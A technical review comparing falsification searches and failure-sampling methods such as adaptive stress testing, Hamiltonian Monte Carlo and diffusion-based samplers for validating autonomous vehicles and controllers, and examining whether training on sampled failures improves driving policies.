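They also warn that the method can get stuck on a local solution. This happened in the crosswalk scenario, where Koren and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to find failures that were more likely than those found by tree search. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) points out that a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances. Each disturbance lowers the search program's reward, so the reward can lead the program away from failures. Go-Explore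 found failures in hard scenarios where tree search and deep reinforcement learning had found none.

The clearest case of a search finding only one failure mode comes from Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk with two pedestrians and collected 25 failures from the search. In all 25, the leading car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian walked up to it.

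Corso and colleagues then added a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those already found. With the same number of iterations, the search again returned 15 failures caused by a pedestrian, but also four in which the leading car braked too little and six in which the second car came too close to the first. So a search can find several failure modes if the engineer rewards variety. But the counts depend on the size of the bonus and don't show how often each kind of failure would occur.

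### Failure rate, density and coverage

The simplest measure of a sampler is its *failure rate*, the share of its runs that fail. A high rate saves simulator time, but it doesn't measure the variety of failures found, because a program that only repeated one failure would have a rate of 100 per cent.

An engineer can detect this kind of collapse by comparing the sampler's runs with true failures from a very long naive Monte Carlo run. In their 2024 study of diffusion-based sampling, Delecki and colleagues used two measures that Naeem and colleagues proposed in 2020 for generative models. Both measures start with a neighbourhood around each true failure that extends to the fifth-nearest other true failure.

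- *Coverage* is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one of the sampler's runs.
- *Density* is the average number of neighbourhoods that each of the sampler's runs falls into, divided by five. It is about 1 for a perfect sampler, and can be higher if the runs crowd into the most common kinds of failure. (It has nothing to do with the probability density P0(x).)

In the two-corner example, a sampler that drew perfectly from the right-hand corner and never from the left would have a failure rate of 100 per cent and a density of about 1. Only its coverage, at about 0.5, would reveal the missing mode. A sampler that repeated one typical failure would have a coverage of about 0.005 when compared with 1,000 true failures.

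Even a perfect sampler would leave a few neighbourhoods empty by chance. If 1,000 fresh draws from p* were compared with 1,000 true failures, they would cover about 97 per cent of the neighbourhoods.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a smoothed failure condition

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Sinha and colleagues used in neural bridge sampling, needs a slope to follow. The failure distribution provides none outside the failure region, because every safe run has a density of zero. In their 2023 study, Delecki and colleagues replaced this sharp edge with a smooth one. Before rescaling, the density of a run becomes

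P0(x) × exp(−Δ(x)² / 2ε)

Here Δ(x) is the distance by which the run misses failure (zero for a failing run), and ε sets how steeply the density falls as that distance grows. With ε = 0.01, a run that misses by 0.1 keeps 61 per cent of its density, and one that misses by 0.3 keeps 1 per cent. A smaller ε brings the smoothed distribution closer to p* but makes it harder to explore.

The sampler calculates the slope by differentiating through the whole simulation, including the controller, so the simulator must be written in code that a program can differentiate. This rules out a true black box. A single Markov chain tends to stay in one failure mode, so Delecki and colleagues ran 10 to 30 chains from different starting points.

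The three test systems are a pendulum that a neural network keeps upright, the pedestrian crossing from the first section, and a lunar lander that fails if it touches down faster than 6 metres per second. The table gives the share of each method's samples that are failures. Particle Gibbs is a Markov chain method that doesn't use gradients.

| Problem | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Particle Gibbs | Naive Monte Carlo |
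|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 98% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 78% | 17% | 0.05% |
| Lunar lander | 16% | 0.024% | 0.003% |

At the crossing, both baselines found only collisions caused by sensor noise. Only Hamiltonian Monte Carlo found failures in which pedestrians swerved or walked into a stopped car.

Missing a failure mode is only weak evidence against naive Monte Carlo, because it produced only about ten collisions in 20,000 runs. A mode that made up 5 per cent of all failures would be absent from ten draws 60 per cent of the time. The result for particle Gibbs is more telling, because all of its roughly 3,400 collisions were of the same kind.

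Neither baseline is a search for one failure, so the study doesn't directly compare sampling with search. The "missed" failures include pedestrians walking into stopped cars, which searches using adaptive stress testing had already found in the 2019 experiment and in Koren and colleagues' work.

The pendulum results also suggest that the sampler drew failures in the wrong proportions. The pendulum can fall in either direction, and the average log-likelihood of the sampled failures was −17.4 in one direction and −28.1 in the other. The overall average was −24.7, which implies that about two thirds of the samples fell in the less likely direction. For naive Monte Carlo, whose failures are true draws from p*, the average was −18.4, so most of its failures probably fell in the more likely direction.

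Separate chains would explain the difference. If each chain stays in the mode where it started, the number of samples from a mode depends on how many chains started near it, not on its probability. The method is good at discovering modes, but its samples are not a reliable measure of their relative frequency.

### Proposals that depend on the state

A run with hundreds of disturbances is hard to sample in one go. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, instead choose the disturbances one step at a time, based on the current state of the simulation. Let v(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure. If disturbance x leads from s to s′, the sampler draws it with probability

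q(x | s) = P0(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s)

For example, if 1 in 1,000 runs from the current state ends in failure, and a disturbance leads to a state from which 1 in 20 runs does, the sampler makes that disturbance 50 times more likely.

This rule samples exactly from p*. Over a whole run, the product of the ratios, v(s₁)/v(s₀) × v(s₂)/v(s₁) × …, simplifies to the last value divided by the first. The first value is p, and the last is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe run, so each failing run has probability P0(x)/p and safe runs never occur.

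Calculating v for every state is difficult. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer used dynamic programming, which starts at the failures and works backwards. They tested a car turning left across traffic, where each car could be in one of 900 states. Two cars have 810,000 joint states, which is manageable, but five have about 590 trillion. So for five cars, they solved the problem separately for each pairing of the tested car with another car, and trained a neural network to combine the four answers.

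With two cars, 17 per cent of the sampler's runs ended in a collision, compared with 0.8 per cent for naive Monte Carlo and 0.9 per cent for the cross-entropy method. With five cars, the figures were 22, 0.11 and 0.27 per cent. In one collision, a driver signalled a turn but drove straight on, and the tested car pulled out too early.

With exact values of v, every run that could fail from its starting point would fail, so a failure rate of around 20 per cent suggests that the values were approximate. The study did not measure coverage. It also allowed only one of the other drivers to do something unusual at each step, which excludes collisions that need two drivers to make mistakes at the same time. Corso's 2021 thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, says that the size of the state space is likely to limit the approach.

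Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, avoid the table of states. A neural network looks at the current state and returns a normal distribution from which to draw the next disturbance. Training works as follows:

1. Draw a set of runs from the current proposal and calculate each one's importance weight, reduced if the run is safe.
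2. Offer each new run as a replacement for an old one. Accept it if its weight is higher, and otherwise with a probability equal to the ratio of the weights.
3. Train the network to make the surviving runs more likely.
4. Repeat, and use the weights of all the runs to estimate p.

The network's proposal depends on the state, so it can learn to push a pendulum whichever way it is already leaning. One proposal then produces falls in both directions. The cross-entropy method in this study used the same normal distribution in every state, and it learned to push only one way.

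The cross-entropy estimates of p were 54 per cent too low on average, about what one would expect from missing one of two similar modes. They varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials, so repeating the test would not have revealed the missing mode. The new method had a typical error of 6 per cent and was also the most accurate on the other three problems, with errors of 9 per cent for a pedestrian crossing, 18 per cent for aircraft collision avoidance and 9 per cent for an F-16 autopilot.

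The smallest of these errors are hard to distinguish from zero. The reference value for the pendulum comes from ten million naive runs with about 200 failures, so it is uncertain by about 7 per cent.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

A *diffusion model* is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. Many image generators work this way. Diffusion-based failure sampling, or DiFS, trains such a model to generate disturbances that cause failures. The user gives it a safety score, and it generates disturbances intended to produce that score. The training uses a falling threshold, like multilevel splitting:

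1. Draw 10,000 runs from P0, simulate them, and train the model on the disturbances and their scores.
2. Set a temporary threshold so that a fixed share of the runs, usually half, fall at or below it. If this is below γ, use γ.
3. Ask the model for disturbances with target scores between γ and the temporary threshold. Simulate them and record the scores they really produce.
4. Add these runs to the earlier ones, lower the threshold in the same way, and retrain the model on the least safe runs collected so far.
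5. Stop when the threshold reaches γ.

The target scores make training faster. On the two-corner problem, DiFS needed about four rounds with them and eight without.

These steps don't guarantee that the samples follow p*. The cross-entropy method weights its runs by P0, and splitting uses P0 to accept or reject each change. DiFS uses P0 only for its first batch, so if the model learns the wrong proportions in an early round, later rounds don't explicitly correct them. Only a comparison with true failures can show how closely its samples match p*.

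Delecki and colleagues made that comparison on five problems. The processing time in the table is for naive Monte Carlo on a single processor core.

| Problem | Disturbances | p | Naive runs | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 million | Negligible |
| Pendulum | 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 million | 3.5 days |
| Road intersection | 96 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 million | 4.2 days |
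| Lunar lander | 400 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 billion | 520 days |
| F-16 autopilot | 1,200 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 million | 4.7 days |

In this study, the lander fails if it misses its landing pad. The F-16 starts at 600 feet, rolled to one side and pointing 30 degrees down. Its autopilot must level the wings and pull up while noise distorts six of its measurements at each of 200 time steps.

DiFS, the cross-entropy method and adaptive stress testing each had 100,000 runs on these two problems. The cross-entropy method used a mixture of two normal distributions. The results are averages over five repetitions.

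| Problem | Method | Failure rate | Density | Coverage | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 | 7.2 |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | – | – | 0.7 |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 | 9.2 |
| F-16 | DiFS | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 | 7.6 |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.16 | 0.002 | 12.9 |

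On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced failures at the highest rate, but its runs came close to only 3 per cent of the true failures. DiFS covered 88 per cent, including drifts in both directions. On the F-16, DiFS covered 98 per cent, as much as fresh draws from p* would.

Adaptive stress testing had a coverage of only 0.002 on the F-16, but it seems to have missed variety within a single failure mode rather than a different way of crashing. Delecki and colleagues looked for separate clusters in the disturbances and found them only in the pendulum and the lander. An engineer who wanted to know how the autopilot fails might have learned much the same from the search as from sampling.

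Coverage also puts a search for the most likely failure at a disadvantage, because that failure can be far from typical ones. In a problem with 1,200 disturbances, the most likely failure has almost no noise except where noise helps to cause the crash, while a typical failure has random noise throughout. Similarly, the most likely point of a normal distribution in 100 dimensions is far from nearly every draw. Even a search that finds the most likely failure could therefore get a coverage close to zero.

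Adaptive stress testing also performed inconsistently on the F-16. Its failure rate was 41 per cent with a standard deviation of 49 points across the repetitions, so it must have produced failures nearly always in some repetitions and almost never in others. A fairer comparison would have included the 2019 bonus for variety, or many separate searches from different starting points. Without that comparison, the results show only that DiFS represents the failure distribution much better than a standard search does, not that no search could find the same modes.

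Nearly all of this evidence comes from one research group. Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford co-authored the main papers on adaptive stress testing as well as the Hamiltonian, state-dependent and diffusion studies. Because the group knows adaptive stress testing well, it is less likely to have compared the samplers with an unfairly weak version of the search, but independent replication would still be useful.

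DiFS took about ten times as long as the cross-entropy method, but less time than adaptive stress testing on both problems, so its running time is a weaker objection than the first comparison alone suggests. It needed far less computation than naive Monte Carlo on the lander. The saving was much smaller on the F-16, where naive Monte Carlo found over 1,000 true failures in a few days on one processor core.

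### A road intersection from four directions

DiFS learns the failures that can follow from one fixed starting situation. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) extended the approach in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* to a car that enters an intersection at varying speeds and positions while another car arrives from the south, north, west or east. Noise distorts the tested car's view of the other car. They trained a separate diffusion model for each direction and compared these models with the cross-entropy method.

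Collecting the true failures took three weeks on a computer cluster. Finding 1,028 collisions for the southern approach alone took 707 million runs.

| Other car comes from | p | Failure rate, diffusion | Failure rate, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 21% | 0% | 0.80 | – |
| North | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
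| West | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The northern approach shows the same trade-off as the lander. The cross-entropy method caused collisions almost three times as often, but they covered a narrower range. Wang and colleagues explain that sampling less certain kinds of failure inevitably produces more safe runs.

These results are less impressive than those for the F-16. From the west, the diffusion model missed more than half of the true failures. From the north, its failure rate was only about six times that of naive Monte Carlo, after 90 hours of training. But from the south, it produced collisions about 150,000 times as often as naive Monte Carlo. Wang and colleagues did not compare the model with adaptive stress testing. They also chose the noise level to get a reasonable number of collisions, so the values of p don't describe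 a real car.

A related study of planning, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), first trained a single model for all four directions. Collisions with cars from the north soon dominated the training data, and the model missed collisions with cars from the other directions.

Some of this concentration follows from p* itself, although it looks like the collapse that samplers are supposed to avoid. If cars arrive equally often from each direction, Wang and colleagues' probabilities imply that 87 per cent of all collisions would involve a car from the north and only about one in 600 a car from the south. A perfect sampler that drew 100 failures would probably find none from the south.

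Sampling failures in proportion to their probability is therefore a different aim from finding every failure mode. An engineer who wants both has to either divide the problem into parts and sample each separately, as Wang and colleagues did, or reward variety directly. Dividing the problem requires knowing in advance which parts matter, which was easy with four roads but would be much harder with an unfamiliar failure inside a neural network.

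### From toy problems to a commercial truck

Warner and colleagues used adaptive stress testing as the search and DiFS as the sampler on the commercial truck from the previous section. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions about 30 times as often as DiFS, so each collision cost 2 cents of computation to find, compared with 52 cents for DiFS.

However, the collisions DiFS found were much more likely. Their noise had an average log-likelihood of −1,491, compared with −2,870 for adaptive stress testing, even though that method is supposed to look for the most likely failure. The collisions from adaptive stress testing also included a rightward error in the truck's view of the other vehicle that wasn't needed to cause a crash.

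The search settings explain part of this. Warner and colleagues tried many settings, and two gave an average log-likelihood between −1,200 and −1,900, similar to DiFS, but a failure rate of only 3 per cent. They chose settings with much higher failure rates for the main experiment. The 1,000 training runs may also have been too few for the search to move from the first collisions it found to more likely ones.

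Warner and colleagues conclude that DiFS finds more diverse failures, but the evidence is thin. Its 300 test runs contained nine collisions, too few to show how many failure modes exist, and the truck could not have avoided four of them by braking. Naive Monte Carlo had found no collisions, so there were no true failures from which to calculate coverage. The search for one failure also did not collapse completely, since its collisions formed three clusters, which Warner and colleagues call distinct failure modes.

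*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, from Arizona State University and Toyota, also uses a diffusion model, but it multiplies the density of each run by exp(βS), where S is a predicted score for how close the run is to failure. If two failures are equally probable, the one with the higher score will appear more often. The samples therefore don't follow p*, though the weighting is reasonable for falsification, which is the method's purpose.

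*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) presents a method for cases where testing the real system is expensive but a simulator or similar system is cheaper to run. The method uses the cheaper system to predict where the real one will fail and corrects these predictions after each real test. It chooses new tests that are both realistic and different from earlier ones. On driving, robot manipulation and four-legged walking tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods, including severe failures that they missed.

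## Does training on varied, likely failures improve a learned system?

Engineers can train a learned system further on the failures they find. One argument for sampling is that varied, likely failures are better training material than one extreme failure. Part of this claim follows from a short derivation. The rest depends on experiments, which mostly favour varied failures but rarely isolate the effect of variety.

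### The gradient of expected loss

Training adjusts the system's parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, in small steps. Each step reduces a *loss*, a number that is higher for worse runs, and the *gradient* of the loss gives the direction of the step. Suppose that only failures have a loss:

ℓ(x, θ) = max(0, γ − f(x, θ))

The loss is zero for safe runs and at the threshold, and grows steadily as the safety measure drops below the threshold. The overall risk is the expected loss L(θ), which is the average of ℓ over runs from P0. Its gradient follows in three steps:

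1. Write the average as an integral: L(θ) = ∫ P0(x) ℓ(x, θ) dx.
2. Differentiate with respect to θ. Safe runs contribute nothing. A change in θ also moves the edge of the failure region, but the loss is zero there, so this movement contributes nothing either. What remains is ∇L = ∫ P0(x) ∇ℓ(x, θ) dx, taken over the failing runs.
3. For a failing run, P0(x) = p × p*(x). Therefore ∇L = p × (average of ∇ℓ over p*).

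Samples from p* therefore give the direction that reduces overall risk fastest. An engineer doesn't need to know p to follow it, because p affects only the length of the step. Runs from P0 would give the same direction on average, but if p is one in a million, only about one run in a million would contribute to the estimate.

A worst-case failure gives the gradient at a single point. Following that gradient is right for reducing the largest possible loss, but it can be bad for reducing risk. In the earlier example, one standard normal disturbance X causes failure beyond 5 in either direction, with p = 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose the engineer can add a correction b, so that the system fails when X − b is beyond 5 in either direction. Averaged over p*, the gradient at b = 0 is zero, because the contributions from the two sides cancel. Training on a worst-case failure at X = 10 would raise b. With b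 = 1, the right-hand failures almost disappear, but the left-hand ones start at −4, and p rises to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 55 times higher. Repeated worst-case training could recover, because a second search would find the left-hand failures and lower b again, but a single round would do harm.

One limit of the derivation is that training can reduce the expected loss L while raising p, by replacing a few severe failures with many mild ones. Giving every failure a loss of 1 would make L equal p, but nearly every run would then have a gradient of zero, because a small change in θ changes the loss only for runs at the edge of the failure region.

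The error in the estimated gradient is smallest when the engineer draws runs in proportion to P0(x) times the size of ∇ℓ, then reweights them. If the loss rises steeply with severity, this sampling favours severe failures more than p* does, so p* is not always the most efficient distribution for training.

### Choosing what to repair

The same reasoning applies when engineers repair a system by hand. Suppose a car fails in 100 of every million runs, in three ways:

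| Invented failure mode | Share of failures | Failures per million runs | Total left after a complete repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun glare hides the car ahead | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Another car cuts in late | 39% | 39 | 61 |
| A lorry runs a red light at high speed | 1% | 1 | 99 |

A worst-case search would probably return the lorry failure. Fixing only that mode can lower p by at most 1 per cent, while fixing the glare failures can lower it by up to 60 per cent. A hundred samples from p* would contain about 60 glare failures, give or take 10, which is accurate enough to set priorities.

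This ranking counts every failure equally. If a collision with the lorry did 100 times as much harm as each other failure, it would account for half the total harm and deserve attention first. An engineer can include severity in the loss but still has to find the failure, and 100 samples from p* would include no collision with the lorry 37 per cent of the time.

A varied set also helps with diagnosis. If glare causes many failures, it will be more common in the set than under P0. With only one failure, an engineer can't distinguish a cause from a coincidence, such as the unnecessary rightward sensor error in the commercial truck crashes found by a search. Engineers can also try several repairs on the same failures and count how many each one prevents.

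### Repairing systems with sampled failures

Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, automate this process. Their method keeps a group of candidate designs and a group of failures, and repeats three steps:

1. Sample new designs that perform well on the current failures.
2. Choose the best of them.
3. Sample new failures for that design, in proportion to P0(x) × exp(cost).

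The last step favours likely disturbances with a high cost, so it resembles sampling from p* but gives severe failures extra weight.

They compared the method with two others. *Domain randomisation* trains on random draws from P0. *Min-max* training alternates between improving the design and searching for the disturbances that most degrade its performance. Their version of min-max also used P0 in the search, so it looked for severe but plausible failures rather than the worst case.

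Dawson and Fan then tested the designs on 100,000 random draws. For a drone formation in uncertain wind and a power grid with failing lines, designs from both of the other methods appeared to have overcome every predicted failure, but the random draws revealed a long tail of bad outcomes. The sampling method predicted the worst outcomes accurately, and its designs were much better for the drones and more robust for the grid, though the grid design had a higher cost in good conditions. On a third problem, in which robots search for hidden targets, the sampling method was slightly better than min-max training but no better than domain randomisation.

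Domain randomisation sometimes achieved a lower average cost, as expected, since it minimises average cost directly. The cost in these problems includes factors such as the price of electricity, which matter in safe runs too, so failures alone don't give the full gradient. Dawson and Fan suggest combining sampled failures with ordinary draws from P0.

*RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) presents their successor method, which samples failures with a penalty like the one in neural bridge sampling. They tested it in 12 simulated environments, including driving, drone flight and grasping with cameras. Every method that searched for failures had the same number of simulator runs, and the final score was the failure rate on 1,000 fresh draws from P0.

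On problems without cameras, RADIUM had lower failure rates than three methods with the same access to gradients: min-max gradient descent, training on a fixed set of random cases, and a reinforcement-learning search for collisions. It also did well on the camera problems. But RADIUM samples designs as well as failures, and on camera problems it can reject steps based on bad gradients, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the variety of the failures.

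Dawson and colleagues also repaired the driving policy of a one-tenth-scale car that had to overtake two others.

| Policy | Failures in 1,000 simulated runs | Failures in 20 runs on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44 | 5 |
| Repaired | 6 | 1 |

The improvement in simulation is clear. On the real car, crashes fell from five to one, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because two equally safe policies would produce a gap this large in the repaired policy's favour about 9 per cent of the time. The repaired policy also drove less aggressively and avoided risky overtaking. Since overtaking was the task, part of the safety gain may have come from not attempting it.

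### A planner that draws failures while driving

A car can also use a failure sampler on the road, without retraining. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* starts from the diffusion models for the four-way intersection, which took 25 seconds to generate 1,000 samples and were too slow for use while driving. *Distillation*, in which a fast model is trained to imitate a slow one, reduced the time to 0.28 seconds. The samples lost some variety, with coverage falling from 0.90 to 0.20 for cars from the north and by smaller amounts for the other directions.

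While the car is still some way from the intersection, the planner repeats four steps:

1. Draw 200 sequences of sensor errors from the fast model.
2. Simulate what would happen with each.
3. Keep the 40 runs in which the cars come closest to each other.
4. Choose the path that keeps the greatest minimum distance from every position the other car takes in those 40 runs.

The planner had 11 collisions in 130,000 simulated runs, while the Intelligent Driver Model, the simple controller it replaced, had 29 in the same number of runs. A difference this large would arise by chance about 0.2 per cent of the time. The planner was not slower, but each controller failed to reach the destination within the time limit in about 86 per cent of its runs.

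The study doesn't clearly show that varied failures caused the improvement, because step 4 is itself a worst-case calculation over a set of plausible runs. For three of the four directions, only about 1 to 2 per cent of the fast model's samples cause a collision, so most of the 40 runs are probably near misses. The new planner also has an optimiser and filters that the old controller lacked. The study doesn't test the same planner with a single worst-case run instead of 40, which would be a useful comparison.

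### Generating crashes during training

Most research on training with failures concerns driving policies that learn by reinforcement learning. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts with recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and changes another car's path so that it threatens the car being trained. A traffic model generates 32 possible paths and a probability for each. The method estimates each path's chance of a collision from how the car being trained has recently driven through that scene, multiplies that estimate by the path's probability, and uses the path with the highest product.

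CAT thus searches for one failure per scene, roughly the most likely crash, but it runs on 400 different scenes, so the training data are still varied. Zhang and colleagues tested the trained policies on another 100 scenes, first with the recorded traffic and then with traffic that CAT generated to cause crashes.

| Training data | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Crash rate, crash-seeking traffic |
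|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Attacks written as fixed rules | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% |
| CAT, crashes generated once before training | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% |
| CAT, crashes regenerated during training | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% |

Regenerating the crashes made a large difference, because the fixed crashes targeted the driving in the original recordings and the policy in training soon drove differently. The rule-based attacks also reduced crashes, but the policy became so cautious that it completed about 10 percentage points less of its route.

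### Varied against worst-case training data

Few experiments directly compare training on varied failures with training on a single worst case. An early one, *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), trained simulated walking and running robots against either one learned adversary or a population of three or five. In every environment, robots trained with at least one of the two population sizes earned more reward than those trained against a single adversary, both in validation and in held-out tests. Testing two population sizes somewhat favors the population method, because only one of them had to beat the single adversary. In one case, the robot trained against a single adversary was no more robust than one given ordinary training, or slightly less.

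The closest test in driving comes from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which presents a training method called ADV-0. Like CAT, ADV-0 generates several possible paths for another car. It then picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(−R/τ), where R is the reward the driving policy would probably earn and τ is a "temperature". The method almost always picks the worst case when τ is close to zero, and the paths become nearly equally likely as τ increases.

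Training at a moderate temperature of 0.1 produced the best policies. Always choosing the worst case gave poorer results, probably because the attacks overwhelmed the policy before it had learned to drive. A temperature of 5, which is close to random choice, also gave poorer results. The training data therefore have to be both varied and concentrated on dangerous runs. A moderate temperature still favours severe cases more than p* would.

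The study also compared whole training methods, averaging over six learning algorithms with five training runs each. The last column averages over recorded traffic and four kinds of adversarial traffic.

| Training method | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Crash rate, average of five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 74.2% | 24.0% |
| ADV-0 with a fixed traffic generator | 16.7% | 71.9% | 25.8% |
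| CAT | 18.3% | 72.0% | 27.9% |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1% | 68.2% | 28.7% |
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 69.2% | 32.0% |

ADV-0 differs from CAT in several ways besides variety. For instance, ADV-0 attacks the policy's whole reward, which also covers progress and comfort, while CAT looks only for collisions. The temperature test is therefore better evidence about the effect of variety than this table.

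To settle the question, an experiment would have to train the same system twice with the same number of simulator runs, once on samples from p* and once on worst-case failures, and then measure p under P0. None of these studies does exactly that. Most also involve systems that fail often, and a policy that crashes in 16 per cent of ordinary scenes produces plenty of failures without a special sampler. The argument for sampling is strongest when failures are one in a million, but there is almost no experimental evidence about training on failures that rare.

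### How training on failures can harm ordinary performance

A useful car must also make progress, so its training combines an ordinary loss with the loss from failures. Under P0, the correct gradient is

(average gradient of the ordinary loss over P0) + p × (average of ∇ℓ over p*)

The factor p now sets the balance between safety and other objectives, as well as the length of the step. If half of a training batch consists of failures, the system trains as though it failed half the time and may become far too cautious.

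Engineers nevertheless use such mixtures routinely. *ScenePilot* (2026) stores 20,000 samples of ordinary experience and 200 from collisions, and draws 80 per cent of each batch from the ordinary samples and 20 per cent from the collision samples. Each stored collision sample therefore appears 25 times as often as an ordinary one. *ScenePilot* then selects the version with the lowest collision rate among those that complete more than 30 per cent of the route, so a very cautious version could still be selected. *Adv-BMT* (2025) pairs every recorded scene with one generated collision scene. Its policies had the lowest collision rate in collision tests and still completed a competitive share of their routes.

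These mixtures probably work partly because many crashes can be avoided with little delay. When avoiding a crash does require slower driving, the proportions in the batch effectively set how much delay is acceptable to prevent one crash, so engineers should choose those proportions deliberately.

Unavoidable crashes are a separate problem. If nothing the car does can change the outcome, the run gives no useful gradient, and the policy may learn only that driving is dangerous. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, trained a traffic generator to produce more scenes in which an expert controller that knew exactly how the other cars would move could avoid a crash. This cut the share of unsolvable scenes from about 4 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

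Policies trained on the solvable scenes crashed in 14.8 per cent of ordinary test scenes and 33.3 per cent of adversarial ones, compared with 16.0 and 35.8 per cent for CAT. The difference in ordinary scenes is small enough to be due to chance. Mei and colleagues then added a model that predicts which scenes the current policy would fail and selects those more often. The crash rates fell to 11.8 per cent in ordinary scenes and 31.4 per cent in adversarial ones, and the policy needed 41 per cent fewer training steps than CAT to bring its crash rate in ordinary scenes below 16 per cent.

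Sampling from p* still produces unavoidable crashes. At the crosswalk, for example, some sampled pedestrians walk into a stopped car. It makes sense to leave these runs out of training, but leaving them out of the estimate of p would change the definition of failure. Worst-case searches have a related fault. *RCG* (2025) criticises CAT and a similar method for favouring collisions so strongly that the other cars often behave unrealistically.

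### The case for min-max training

If min-max training reduces the largest loss over a set of disturbances to zero, no disturbance in that set can cause a failure, however improbable it is. Sampling can't provide a guarantee this strong. The guarantee doesn't depend on P0, which matters most when an attacker chooses the disturbance. It also rules out severe failures that are too rare to appear among samples from p*.

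The true maximum is hard to find. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that for most modern models, including neural networks, finding the worst disturbance is a non-convex problem. A search can therefore stop at a local maximum and miss a worse disturbance. This happened to the min-max baseline in Dawson and Fan's experiments, which reported success before random tests revealed many failures.

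The ADV-0 paper proves that the policy's expected reward in real traffic is at least its reward in adversarial traffic, minus a penalty that grows with the divergence between the two. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, which makes rewards count slightly less at each later step, the penalty is about 140 × V × √D, where V is the highest possible value and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty exceeds V itself unless D is below about 0.00005. The guarantee has little practical force, because traffic that close to real traffic would hardly be adversarial.

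Worst-case training often reduces an image classifier's accuracy on ordinary images. As a compromise, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, require the classifier to withstand most disturbances rather than all. They prove that in some high-dimensional settings this does not reduce ordinary accuracy. They also prove that it needs no more training data than ordinary learning, whereas worst-case training can need arbitrarily more. An aircraft, though, would have to withstand all but about one in a billion disturbances, and the failures that matter would all be among those excluded.

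### Why old failures go out of date

A repair changes which runs fail, so it also changes p*. Let r be the share of old failures that still fail after the repair, and n the share of previously safe runs that now fail. The new failure probability is

p_new = p × r + (1 − p) × n

Engineers can rerun the old failures to estimate r, the fraction that a repair prevents, but not n, the fraction of previously safe runs that it causes to fail. Suppose the failure probability p is 1 in 10,000 and a repair prevents 90 per cent of the old failures. If it also makes 1 in 5,000 previously safe runs fail, p_new is about 0.00001 + 0.0002, or 2.1 in 10,000, so the system fails about twice as often as before.

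Fixing one kind of failure changes the proportions of those that remain, even if the repair causes no new failures. In the table of invented failures, fixing the glare failures would raise the share of late cut-ins from 39 to 97.5 per cent. An engineer who kept training on the original samples would spend most of the effort on glare failures that had already been fixed.

Dawson and colleagues therefore sample again after each round of repair, and warn that outdated failures can make engineers overconfident. The gap between the two versions of CAT supports their approach, as does the smaller gap between ADV-0 with and without a fixed traffic generator. The intersection planner's samplers learned from failures of the old controller, and nobody sampled the new planner's failures to see whether they were different.

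### Why training failures can't serve as the certification test

A system trained on a set of failures should pass a test on those same failures. Passing shows that r is small for that set. It doesn't show how the system handles similar failures it hasn't seen, and it gives no information about n.

To estimate p for certification, engineers need to stop changing the system and then do new runs. Dawson and Fan did this on a small scale with their 100,000 random draws. When failures are too rare for random draws to find enough of them, the old failures can still help engineers choose a proposal distribution for importance sampling, but the estimate must still come from new runs.

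A proposal based only on old failures could miss new ones that the repair has created. Engineers can reduce this risk by drawing a tenth of the runs from P0. This also limits each run's weight to 10, so one surprising failure can't dominate the estimate. But a new failure mode with a probability of one in a million would still turn up only about once in ten million runs, so engineers also need to search the final system for failures again.

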